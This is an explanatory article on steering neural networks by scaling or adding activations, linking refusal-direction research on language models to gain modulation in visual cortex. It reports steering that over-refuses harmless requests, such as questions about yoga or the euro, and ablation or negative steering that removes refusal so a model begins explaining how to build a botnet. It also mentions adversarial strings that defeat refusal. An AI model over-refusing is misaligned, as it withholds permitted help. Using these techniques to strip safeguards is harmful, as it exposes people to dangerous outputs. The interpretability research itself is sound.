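# Scaling Existing Signals or Adding New Ones: Two Ways to Steer Neural Networks

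## Two ways to change a network's signals

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone with access to these numbers can change the network's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. One way is to multiply a signal the network already produces, to strengthen or weaken its effect. The other is to add a signal from outside. Neuroscientists draw the same distinction for brain cells, calling the first gain modulation and the second additive input.

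When someone asks a language model for bomb-making instructions, a few components inside the model may react to the word "bomb", but too weakly to make it refuse. An engineer can amplify that reaction. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compared prompts that differ in a single word (how to make a "bomb", how to make a "model"), found the components whose attention shifted to the harmful word, and multiplied their output by a constant. They did the same to later components that help produce the refusal. They then tested six models on harmful requests that carried a string of text optimized to defeat refusal. The share of safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, and average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7%.

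The engineer can also add a refusal signal to every request, regardless of the signals the request already produces in the model. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) did this to a small Qwen model, which then refused both to write a story romanticizing suicide and to name two countries that use the euro. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) added a refusal signal to a Gemma model, which then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

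These experiments can't establish that scaling is more selective than adding, because they used different models, intervened in different places at different strengths, and scored different prompts. The multiplier that Chu and colleagues used also applies to every prompt. It has little effect on a harmless prompt only if the components it multiplies are barely active, and a question about the history of the atomic bomb might well activate them.

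### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, sums the results, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The weights are fixed after training, but the neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, meaning a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Writing r for the residual stream, a layer does this twice:

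r ← r + Attention(Norm(r))

r ← r + MLP(Norm(r))

The attention step consists of several attention heads, which move information between tokens. While the model processes the last token of a request, a head can copy information from the earlier token "bomb" to that position. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block of artificial neurons that works on one token's vector at a time, so its neurons can use information about "bomb" at the last token only if the heads have already moved it there.

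Each of these components adds a vector to the stream. A head computes a short vector z, and a weight matrix W converts it into a vector Wz of the stream's size. An MLP neuron computes a single number, its activation a, and writes a times its own fixed vector w, so a determines how much the neuron writes and w determines the direction. Scaling W or w is therefore an easy way to turn one component up or down. For example, multiplying the matrix or vector by 1.5 makes everything that component writes 50% larger. Chu and colleagues scaled their heads and neurons this way, by editing the weights.

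Norm stands for a normalization layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters the next component. The stream itself keeps its length, or norm, but the components that take input from it respond mainly to the mix of signals in it. Doubling the entire stream barely changes the next component's input. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

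### Firing rates and tuning curves

Brain cells communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A cell's firing rate, measured in spikes per second, is roughly analogous to an activation in an artificial network. To find out what a cell responds to, experimenters show an animal a series of stimuli that differ in one property, such as the orientation of a bar, and plot the firing rate against that property. This plot is the cell's tuning curve, often a bump that peaks at the cell's preferred orientation.

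A hypothetical cell fires at 10, 40 and 10 spikes per second for three orientations. A gain of 1.5 multiplies these rates to 15, 60 and 15, which widens the gap between the best and worst orientations from 30 to 45 but keeps their ratio at 4 to 1. Adding 10 to each original rate instead gives 20, 50 and 20, which keeps the gap at 30 but lowers the ratio to 2.5 to 1.

Salinas (2004), in *Context-dependent selection of visuomotor maps*, describes a classic example from parietal area 7a, a part of the cortex whose cells respond to things seen at particular places. The direction of the animal's gaze changes how strongly such a cell responds. If x is the position of the stimulus and y the angle of gaze, then

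rate = g(y) × f(x)

where f is the tuning curve and g the gain. A change of gaze makes the curve taller or flatter and leaves its peak where it was. An additive cell would instead follow g(y) + f(x), and the whole curve would move up or down.

Telling the two apart in a real cell takes only a straight line. *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors*, a study of the mouse cortex, shows how: *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing* plots a neuron's response to each stimulus under a drug against its response to the same stimulus without the drug. A slope above 1 points to multiplication. A slope of 1 with a raised intercept points to addition. (The made-up cell gives a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of 0 in the first case, and a slope of 1 and an intercept of 10 in the second.)

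In real neurons, additive and multiplicative changes often occur together. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* describes two studies of the auditory cortex in which switching a class of inhibitory neurons on or off had both effects at once. "Additive" can also refer to a change in a neuron's input rather than its output. In *Heterogeneous gain distributions in neural networks I*, Jiménez Rodríguez, Cordero Ceballos and Sanchez (2018) define gain as the slope of the curve that relates a neuron's input current to its firing rate, and an additive change as a shift of that curve along the current axis. Because this addition happens before the cell's nonlinearity, it need not raise firing by the same amount at every input level.

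Researchers usually define gain modulation as a change in the size of a neuron's response that leaves its selectivity unchanged. It was already an established topic in 2000, when Emilio Salinas and Peter Thier called it "a major computational principle of the central nervous system" in the title of an article. According to *The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control*, Salinas and Thier noted that some researchers find it hard to distinguish selectivity from modulation.

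### Steering by addition

In language models the additive method came into wide use later. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompt "Love" and on the prompt "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model worked on other text. Without the addition, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With it, the continuation was a declaration of love. Earlier researchers had searched for such vectors by gradient descent, a slow numerical optimization; Turner and colleagues needed two prompts and a subtraction. They called the method activation addition. The general form is

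h' = h + αv

where h is an activation vector, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. Normally v and α are the same for every prompt, so the steering vector acts as an extra bias. A negative α pushes the other way, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the formula in both directions, to induce refusal and to suppress it.

Most later work builds v from many examples instead of two. Arditi and colleagues ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, for each token position just after the instruction. For each layer and position, they subtracted the average vector for the harmless set from the average for the harmful set, which cancels whatever the two sets have in common on average. If the harmful average were (5, 2, 1) and the harmless average were (1, 2, 1), the difference would be (4, 0, 0).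 They then tested the resulting candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that controlled refusal best with little other change in the model's behavior.

A difference-of-means vector has a natural length as well as a direction, because adding it with α = 1 moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. The vector also includes any accidental difference between the two sets of examples. Studies differ in the examples they use and in how they compute the direction, so the "refusal direction" may differ from one paper to the next. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts prompts that the model refuses with prompts it answers. Chu and colleagues average over the responses the model writes, and Lee and colleagues replace the subtraction of averages with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples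 vary most. There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that they pointed different ways, although steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

### Steering by multiplication

The multiplicative counterpart is

h' = Gh

where G sets the gain. In the simplest version G is one number for a whole vector. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned such a number for each of many places in a model. A single number can lengthen a vector, shorten it or (if negative) reverse it, whereas an added vector can turn it in any direction.

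G can also act on something smaller. Applied to one attention head, it multiplies what the head writes before that joins the residual stream. Applied to a set of neurons, it is a diagonal matrix, which simply means that each neuron has a factor of its own. It can even act on one direction in the stream. If u is that direction as a vector of length 1, then

G = I + (g − 1)uuᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. This multiplies the part of h that lies along u by g and leaves the rest alone. A gain of 1 has no effect, and a gain of 0 deletes the direction, which Arditi and colleagues call directional ablation.

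Suppose a network's signal consists of two numbers, the first of which measures refusal. If the signal is (4, 3), doubling the first number gives (8, 3), and so does adding (4, 0). If the signal is (0, 3), doubling the first number changes nothing, but adding (4, 0) changes the signal to (4, 3).

If G could be any matrix, the definition would include methods that add a new signal. AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, follows the rule h' = h + λΔh, with a strength λ and a learned matrix Δ. This is formally multiplication, since it equals (I + λΔ)h. But training pushes Δh toward zero for harmless prompts and toward one fixed refusal vector for malicious ones. The method therefore supplies a refusal signal on some prompts rather than amplifying an existing one, so it belongs with addition, and G is better restricted to rescaling. Lee and colleagues reach a similar result by adding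 their refusal vector only when the model's activations resemble a stored pattern for harmful requests. With this condition, the model did answer the question about the euro. Additive methods can thus depend on the input, so a comparison between a fixed vector and a gain change varies both the operation and whether its effect depends on the input.

### Three questions and how to measure them

The usual tests of whether a network keeps its abilities are accuracy on standard benchmarks, before and after the change, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Turner and colleagues built a steering vector for weddings and tested GPT-2 XL on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. Perplexity fell on the wedding sentences and held steady on the others. A fair comparison of methods also needs to equalize their strength, because almost any method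 is harmless if it is weak enough. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) does this by strengthening each vector until the model's prediction loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, has risen by 0.5, and then comparing the effects. In the usual units, that is a rise in perplexity of about 65%.

Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a steered network stays close to its ordinary internal states. Sheng and colleagues reduce activations to two dimensions and plot them before and after steering. In their plots, an earlier additive method shifts the activations of harmless prompts considerably, while AlphaSteer hardly moves them. This comparison measures how far steering moves an activation, which is different from how unusual its new position is. If steering moves a harmless prompt's activation in among those of prompts the model normally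 refuses, the activation has moved far but may still look ordinary. A much smaller shift, along a direction in which activations hardly ever vary, can produce an off-distribution state, one unlike any that normal inputs produce.

Another measure is reliability, the share of prompts on which the change does what its designer wanted. For refusal, the test prompts have to include harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones. Reliability can also differ between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to three families of models, on prompts they would otherwise have accepted. Refusals rose sharply in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the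 effect of steering vectors also varies substantially with the layer they are added to. If an experiment adds a signal at a poor layer and scales one at a good layer, the difference in results will mostly reflect the choice of layer.

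## What scaling and adding do mathematically

Take a residual stream with only two numbers, h = (3, 4). The second number measures refusal, and the first stands for everything else in the stream. Adding the steering vector (0, 5) gives (3, 9), and so does multiplying the second number by 2.25. From this one prompt nobody could tell which of the two an engineer had used. The results differ once the prompt starts from another refusal value:

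| Activation | After adding (0, 5) | After multiplying the second number by 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 5) | (3, 0) |
| (3, −4) | (3, 1) | (3, −9) |

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, say the main difference between amplifying a direction and adding an offset is that a gain can't create a signal that isn't there. The gain does worse in the bottom row, where the negative value means that the model is inclined to answer and multiplying strengthens that inclination. If someone disguises a request for bomb-making instructions so well that its refusal value is negative, the gain makes the model more likely to comply.

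*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) treats the same property as a strength, because scaling preserves the sign of an activation and adapts to its size, whereas adding a constant vector ignores differences between inputs and can distort useful directions. But preserving the sign is a strength only if the sign was right to begin with. Addition raises the refusal value by 5 in every row, which helps if (3, −4) came from the disguised bomb request but does harm if it came from a question about yoga.

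These verdicts on the gain assume that 0 means "no signal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that nothing justifies this, since typical activations often lie far from zero and the typical level of a behavior is rarely "none". Suppose that harmless prompts average −4 on the refusal number and harmful ones average 4. The neutral point is then −4, and amplifying refusal should mean stretching the distance from −4. A value y becomes

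−4 + 2.25(y + 4) = 2.25y + 5

so that 4, 0 and −4 turn into 14, 5 and −4. The prompt at 0, which the plain gain left alone, now moves to 5, because it was already halfway between the harmless average and the harmful one. The right-hand side of the formula is a gain of 2.25 plus an addition of 5. Amplifying a signal whose neutral point isn't zero therefore takes both operations.

### What normalization cancels

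Before a component reads the residual stream, a normalization layer rescales it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the models that use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries, and γ ⊙ multiplies each entry by its own factor, which the model learned in training. If we ignore those factors, dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the vector to (6, 8) also doubles the root mean square, to 7.07, so the result is the same and the next component receives the same input. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this invariance holds for any rescaling of the input but not for shifts.

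An older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation. Like RMSNorm, it cancels rescaling, but it also cancels the addition of the same number to every entry. A steering vector of (5, 5) would therefore affect a component that reads the stream through RMSNorm but not one that reads it through LayerNorm. Real steering vectors are seldom that uniform, but LayerNorm still removes whatever part of them is.

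Doubling the stream still affects later layers, because normalization rescales only the copy that each component reads. Suppose the next component responds to its input by writing (3, 0). Adding this to the original stream, (3, 4), gives (6, 4). Adding it to the doubled stream, (6, 8), gives (9, 8), which has the same direction as (4.5, 4). The effect on later components is the same as if the component had written only (1.5, 0) to the original stream. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, call the cause "layernorm blindness". Attention and MLP blocks can't detect the length of the stream, but the impact of what they write depends on it. A gain above 1 on the whole stream therefore increases the influence of what earlier layers have written relative to what later layers will write, and a gain below 1 reduces it. The gain makes no difference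 only when it is applied after the last layer, just before the final normalization.

Streams also get longer without any intervention. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes an idealized case in which each of L layers writes an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is L, so a later layer has to write a vector of length about √L (4 after 16 layers) to overwrite what is there. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which makes the stream roughly eight times as long over that model's 48 layers. The post's favored explanation is that it is hard for a model to cancel old features but easy to outweigh them by writing each new one slightly larger.

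This growth affects addition more than multiplication. Late in a network, the example vector might be (30, 40) instead of (3, 4). Adding (0, 5) gives (30, 45), which changes the direction only slightly. A gain of 2.25 on the second component gives (30, 90), which points in the same direction as (3, 9). Consistent with this, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) finds that additive coefficients need careful tuning at each layer. An experiment that adds a vector of one fixed length at several layers is therefore testing several strengths, which would also confound a comparison with a gain at those layers.

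Normalization divides every entry by the same number, so it can undo only a change that multiplied every entry by the same number. Scaling a single component doesn't do that. If one attention head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4). Multiplying the second head's output by 2.25 changes the sum to (3, 9), and after normalization the next component receives (0.45, 1.34) instead of (0.85, 1.13). The ratio of the second entry to the first has risen from 1.33 to 3, and normalization can't undo this because it preserves ratios.

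The refusal signal has grown by only 19%, though, while the other number has fallen by almost half, although it wasn't scaled. With two entries, amplifying one mostly means suppressing the other. A real stream has thousands of entries and dozens of heads write to it, so one head usually accounts for a small part of its length. Scaling that head by 2.25 hardly changes the root mean square, so nearly the whole increase remains after normalization. The suppression becomes noticeable when the gain is very large or covers many components. An addition that moves the stream to the same point causes the same suppression.

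The next layer may also counteract the change. In five of the seven model families that Patrawala and colleagues examined, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's. To test whether this was causal, they scaled one layer's output in the next layer's input from zero to double its normal strength, and the opposition grew about linearly. When they removed the output entirely, some layers partly restored it.

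They then worked out how a layer responds to small changes in different directions. If the layer responds to a change Δ by adding λΔ, the stream ends up with (1 + λ)Δ. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together account for only about 15% of its variance. Many of these had a λ near −1, so the layer removed nearly all of the change, and others had a λ near 0.5, so the layer reinforced it. In the running example, the gain has added (0, 5) to the stream. With λ = −1, the next layer writes (0, −5), which returns the refusal value to 4. With λ = 0.5, it writes (0, 2.5), which raises the value to 11.5. (A change of 5 is too large for the approximation, but the arithmetic shows the range of effects.) The next layer receives only the sum, so it would respond the same way to a steering vector of (0, 5). How well either method works therefore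 depends partly on whether the next layer erases changes in the direction it uses.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A model that refuses more often may have become better at recognizing harmful requests, or merely more inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes these two possibilities. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average signals for two kinds of input, divided by the noise, which is the standard deviation around each average. The criterion is the threshold above which the system responds. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* defines a change of criterion as one that makes correct detections ("hits") and false alarms rise or fall together, while the distance between the two signal distributions stays the same.

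If the refusal signal averages 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, with noise of 1, then d′ = 2. A gain of 2 moves the averages to 0 and 4 but also doubles the noise to 2, so d′ is still 2. The theory's simplest account of attention leaves out this increase in noise. In *Two different mechanisms support selective attention at different phases of training*, gain raises d′ by widening the distance between two average responses, which works only if the noise doesn't grow along with it.

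Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, proved a more general result for a single model neuron. If the neuron's output always rises with its input, changing the gain may change which threshold is best, but it can't change how well the neuron performs at the best threshold. Such a function only relabels the inputs, so two inputs that overlapped before still overlap.

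The situation changes if more noise enters after the gain. Write Δ for the distance between the averages, σ₁ for the noise before the gain, σ₂ for the noise after it, and g for the gain. Then

d′ = gΔ / √(g²σ₁² + σ₂²)

With later noise of 2 and no gain, d′ is 2/√(1 + 4) = 0.89. With a gain of 2, it rises to 4/√(4 + 4) = 1.41, because the gain amplifies the signal and the early noise but not the later noise. However large the gain, d′ can't exceed its original value of 2, so gain can protect information as it passes through a network but can't add any. *Imagery*, a study of how mental images interfere with seeing, uses nearly the same formula but multiplies the signal and the early noise by separate factors. If the noise factor is large enough, amplification lowers sensitivity.

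Adding a constant moves both averages by the same amount and leaves the noise alone, so d′ stays where it was. What changes is their position relative to the threshold. Suppose the model refuses whenever the signal exceeds 1:

| Change | Later noise | d′ | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| Gain of 2 | none | 2 | 93% | 31% |
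| Adding 1 | none | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| None | 2 | 0.89 | 67% | 33% |
| Gain of 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 86% | 36% |
| Adding 1 | 2 | 0.89 | 81% | 50% |

Adding 1 to the signal has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 1 to 0. Without later noise, scaling is also equivalent to moving the threshold, so doubling the signal has the same effect as halving the threshold. A rise in refusals after scaling therefore doesn't prove that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Scaling has a real advantage only in the lower half of the table, where it catches far more harmful requests with a few extra false alarms.

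A language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so the closest equivalent of noise is variation between prompts that is unrelated to harm. Later noise is then whatever other components write along the same direction. On this reading, whether amplification helps depends on where it is applied. Amplifying one head that responds to harm raises its signal relative to what the other components write, whereas amplifying the refusal direction after all components have written to it scales signal and noise equally.

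Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also tested the argument on a small trained network. Dopamine and norepinephrine make brain cells more responsive, and the researchers represented this effect as a gain on each unit's input. The network had to report when two successive letters were identical. With noise in its intermediate and output units, it missed 13.0% of the repetitions and gave false alarms on 0.75% of the other trials. Raising the gain of those units from 1.0 to 1.1 cut the misses to 6.6% and left the false alarms almost unchanged, at 0.78%. People who took the stimulant methylphenidate improved similarly on the same task, from 11.7% misses to 5.5%. When the researchers raised the gain only on the final response unit, after which no more noise entered, performance stayed the same, as their theorem requires. They also suggested that high gain could eliminate a weak signal early on in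 favor of a stronger one, although later layers might have built the weak one into something useful.

The rule that addition only moves the threshold also has an exception. The rule holds as long as the steps that follow are linear, or at least never give two different inputs the same output. But many artificial neurons turn every negative total into zero. If harmless requests produce a total of −3 in such a neuron and harmful ones −1, its output is 0 for both and the distinction is lost. Adding 4 to the total gives 1 and 3, which restores the distinction and so improves sensitivity. Multiplying by 2 gives −6 and −2, and the output is still 0 for both, as it would be with any positive gain.

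Real steering vectors pass through many nonlinear layers, and they can reduce sensitivity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) added a fear-related vector to a model that rates damage to buildings from pictures. The criterion for rating damage "Red" fell from 1.354, a strong reluctance, to −0.161, which is nearly neutral, and sensitivity fell from 1.521 to 1.028. The model's macro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy, still improved because 37 of the 65 test cases were Red and the unsteered model had rarely used that rating. Steering in the opposite direction eliminated the model's sensitivity, and the model stopped giving the Red rating.

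Prompts can shift the criterion with less effect on sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) altered response bias through the prompt, for instance by stating a base rate, and d′ changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) used steering to change how readily 16 models act, and considered only strengths at which d′ stayed within 25% of its original value. Because of that restriction, its results can show that steering moves the criterion, but not that it usually leaves sensitivity intact. None of these experiments tested scaling, so they can't show whether it would have preserved more sensitivity.

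### Where addition becomes multiplication

The same intervention can be an addition at one point in a network and a multiplication at the next, most clearly in attention. An attention head gives each token it can attend to a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit to get the token's unnormalized weight, and divides each weight by the total to get shares that sum to 1. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 0 have weights of 7.39 and 1, so the second token's share is 1/8.39, or 0.12.

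Adding ln 4, about 1.39, to the second logit raises its weight from 1 to e^(0 + ln 4) = 4 and its share to 4/11.39, or 0.35. In general, adding b to a logit multiplies the weight by e^b. *COMPASS* (2025), a method for reducing hallucinations, uses this identity to strengthen a model's attention to the context it was given. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) derives the identity starting from an earlier method, which multiplied the shares of all tokens outside a highlighted passage by a factor below 1 and then rescaled all shares to sum to 1. Adding the logarithm of that factor to those tokens' logits gives the same result. In the example, cutting the first token's weight to a quarter also gives the second token a share of 0.35.

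So a method that its designers describe as an additive bias acts as a gain on attention. A token that the head can't attend to has a logit of minus infinity and a weight of 0, which no finite bias can change. The boost is also relative. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) shows for a simplified model that a bias B gives each relevant instruction an advantage of e^B over each relevant competitor. Because this advantage grows exponentially, a bias that looks small can overwhelm everything else, and *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) caps the bias for this reason.

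Adding a bias to the chosen tokens' logits and scaling their attention shares directly are the same operation if both multiply the tokens' weights by the same factor and then rescale the shares to sum to 1. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) compared the two methods, and scaling did worse, especially when the aim was to give the instructions a large share. That gap must come from some other detail, such as how each version normalized the shares or set the factor, so it isn't evidence against multiplication itself.

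Softmax also produces the probabilities of the next token, so a steering vector that adds ln 4 to the logit of "Sorry" and leaves the other logits unchanged multiplies the odds of that word by 4. Brain cells could also turn addition into multiplication. If a cell's firing rate grew exponentially with its input, adding ln 1.5 to the input would turn rates of 10, 40 and 10 spikes per second into 15, 60 and 15. A recording of the firing rate would show only multiplication, even though the cause was an extra input.

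Multiplication can just as well look like addition. If a head writes the vector Wz, scaling it by g gives

gWz = Wz + (g − 1)Wz

which is the original output plus another vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* writes its own rule in this form, as x + γx, where γ sets the strength. With a gain of 2.25, the added vector in the running example is (0, 5) when the refusal value is 4, (0, 0) when it is 0 and (0, −5) when it is −4. The vector depends on the input, and it always lies in a direction that the head was already writing. If a head happened to write the same vector on every prompt, scaling it would simply be additive steering.

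Scaling and adding differ in how they can be built into a model's weights. Glass and colleagues show that an engineer can permanently build the amplification of a direction into the matrix W, because both are linear and combine into a single matrix. A constant offset can't go into W, since any matrix turns a zero input into a zero output. An engineer must either store the offset in a separate bias term or add it each time the model runs.

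### One formula for both

Scaling and adding are both special cases of

h′ = Ah + b

where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Mathematicians call this an affine map. Pure addition leaves A as the identity matrix I, and pure scaling leaves b at zero. Several other ways of editing activations fit the formula as well. In the table, u is the refusal direction (0, 1), and the last three columns show what each operation does to the three example vectors.

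| Operation | A | b | (3, 4) | (3, 0) | (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 5 | I | 5u | (3, 9) | (3, 5) | (3, 1) |
| Gain of 2.25 | I + 1.25uuᵀ | 0 | (3, 9) | (3, 0) | (3, −9) |
| Ablation | I − uuᵀ | 0 | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Clamping at 9 | I − uuᵀ | 9u | (3, 9) | (3, 9) | (3, 9) |
| Reflection | I − 2uuᵀ | 0 | (3, −4) | (3, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Rotation by 90° | rotation matrix | 0 | (−4, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |

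Ablation is a gain of 0 and reflection is a gain of −1, so both are multiplications. Clamping sets the refusal value to a chosen number regardless of its previous value, which combines an ablation with an addition. Rotation has no constant term, but it mixes the two numbers, so it isn't a gain in the sense used so far. For example, it can turn (3, 0), which has no refusal signal, into (0, 3), which has only a refusal signal.

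Marshall and colleagues built their method, affine concept editing, on clamping. They remove the component along the refusal direction, put back the average value for harmless prompts, and add α times the difference between the harmful and harmless averages. If those averages are 4 and −4, then α = 0 sets every prompt to −4 and α = 1 sets every prompt to 4. α therefore determines the result regardless of the prompt, which plain addition can't do. With plain addition, α = 0 means no intervention, and Llama 3 8B refused to help build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). With affine concept editing, it started to explain how at α = 0 and refused even to give advice on changing careers at α = 1. In practice the control was imperfect, and values slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best.

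Their experiments also show that the zero point matters. Ablation sets the refusal value to 0, which may be a value that neither harmless nor harmful prompts normally produce. In Hermes Eagle, a language model with a recurrent design instead of a transformer, ablation produced strings of random characters. Restoring the harmless average gave coherent text. As the table shows, clamping gives all three inputs the same value along the refusal direction (in signal detection terms, d′ is 0), so later components can no longer use that direction to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

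Some methods use the general formula without restricting A to a single direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists one that gives a set of activations the same average and pattern of variation as another set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes another, which calculates A and b directly from a formula instead of learning them by trial and error. These methods scale and add at once, so it would make little sense to label them simply additive or multiplicative.

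Vu and Nguyen offer a different way to unify the field. If normalization makes the length of an activation irrelevant, only its direction matters, and every change of direction is a rotation. Measured from the refusal axis, (3, 4) lies at an angle of 37° and (3, 9) at 18°, so adding (0, 5) rotates the vector by 18° toward refusal. The same addition rotates (3, 0) by 59° and (3, −4) by 72°, so it acts most strongly on the prompts with the least refusal signal. The gain of 2.25 rotates (3, 4) by 18° toward refusal and (3, −4) by 18° away from it, but it has no effect on (3, 0) or any other prompt whose refusal signal is exactly zero.

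The equivalence with rotation is only approximate, as Vu and Nguyen acknowledge, because normalization stabilizes lengths without fixing them. It also holds only for the next component that reads the stream. Length still determines how much later layers' contributions count. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) point out that a single additive coefficient changes both angle and length, which affect the steered model differently.

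Vu and Nguyen's own method is not affine. It rotates the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane to a target angle, keeping its length. If the target is the refusal axis, here the second coordinate, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both become (0, 5), while (3, 0) becomes (0, 3). An affine map preserves midpoints, so it would send (3, 0), the midpoint of the other two points, to (0, 5). Like addition, the method can create a refusal signal where there was none, but the size of that signal depends on the other activity in the plane.

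## Recordings of attention in visual cortex

Much of the biological evidence on scaling and adding comes from monkeys trained to attend to one stimulus while ignoring another. Attention here means what the animal concentrates on, which is unrelated to a transformer's attention heads. A cell in visual cortex responds only to things in one small part of the view, its receptive field. The monkey stares at a dot on a screen while the experimenter shows one stimulus inside the recorded cell's receptive field and another outside it. On some trials the monkey earns juice by judging the first stimulus, and on others by judging the second. The screen looks the same either way, so if the monkey keeps its eyes still, any difference in the cell's firing rate must come from within the brain.

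To tell scaling from addition, experimenters vary the stimulus and plot a cell's firing rates with attention against its rates without attention. The same straight-line test works for comparing a cell with and without a drug. Experimenters can also record before any stimulus appears. Scaling would not change the rate of a silent cell, but most visual cells fire a little without a stimulus, which makes the result harder to interpret.

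### Scaled tuning curves

In *Effects of Attention on Orientation-Tuning Functions of Single Neurons* (1999), McAdams and Maunsell recorded from two rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a patch of stripes at one of twelve orientations appeared in the cell's receptive field, and a colored blob appeared on the opposite side of the screen. Both vanished after half a second, and a new pair appeared half a second later. The monkey had to release a lever if the item it was attending to matched the earlier one. It attended to the stripes until it had completed 24 trials correctly, then to the color for another 24, and continued to alternate. The researchers recorded from 262 cells in V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, and 135 in V1, the first stage in the cortex.

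In a typical V4 cell, attention raised the height of the tuning curve from 40 to 57 spikes per second and left its width and preferred orientation unchanged. Of the 262 V4 cells, 197 had a clear tuning curve in both conditions. Attention raised the height of these curves by a median of 26% and didn't consistently widen or narrow them. In V1 the increase was 8%.

McAdams and Maunsell then averaged all the V4 cells and plotted the attended response to each orientation against the unattended one. The twelve points lay almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.32. The line didn't pass through zero, though. It passed through the rate at which the cells fired without a stimulus, and attention left that rate alone (the median was 3.6 spikes per second in both conditions). So attention multiplied only the response above this baseline. For a cell with the median baseline, that gives

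attended rate = 3.6 + 1.32 × (unattended rate − 3.6)

and a rate of 13.6 would rise to 16.8. Neuroscientists call this response gain. If attention multiplied the baseline too, they would call it activity gain. The right-hand side also equals 1.32 times the unattended rate minus 1.15, so it is a gain plus a constant, just like the amplification of a refusal signal whose neutral point isn't zero.

Two earlier studies concluded that attention narrows tuning curves. McAdams and Maunsell attribute this mainly to measuring width at some fraction of the peak rate without first subtracting the cell's response to its worst orientation. Suppose a curve with a standard deviation of 40° rises from a floor of 10 to a peak of 40. It falls to half its peak, 20, at 59° from the preferred orientation. A gain of 1.5 on the part above the floor raises the peak to 55, and the curve now falls to half its peak,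 27.5, at 55° from the preferred orientation. The curve seems to have narrowed by 4°, although its standard deviation is still 40°.

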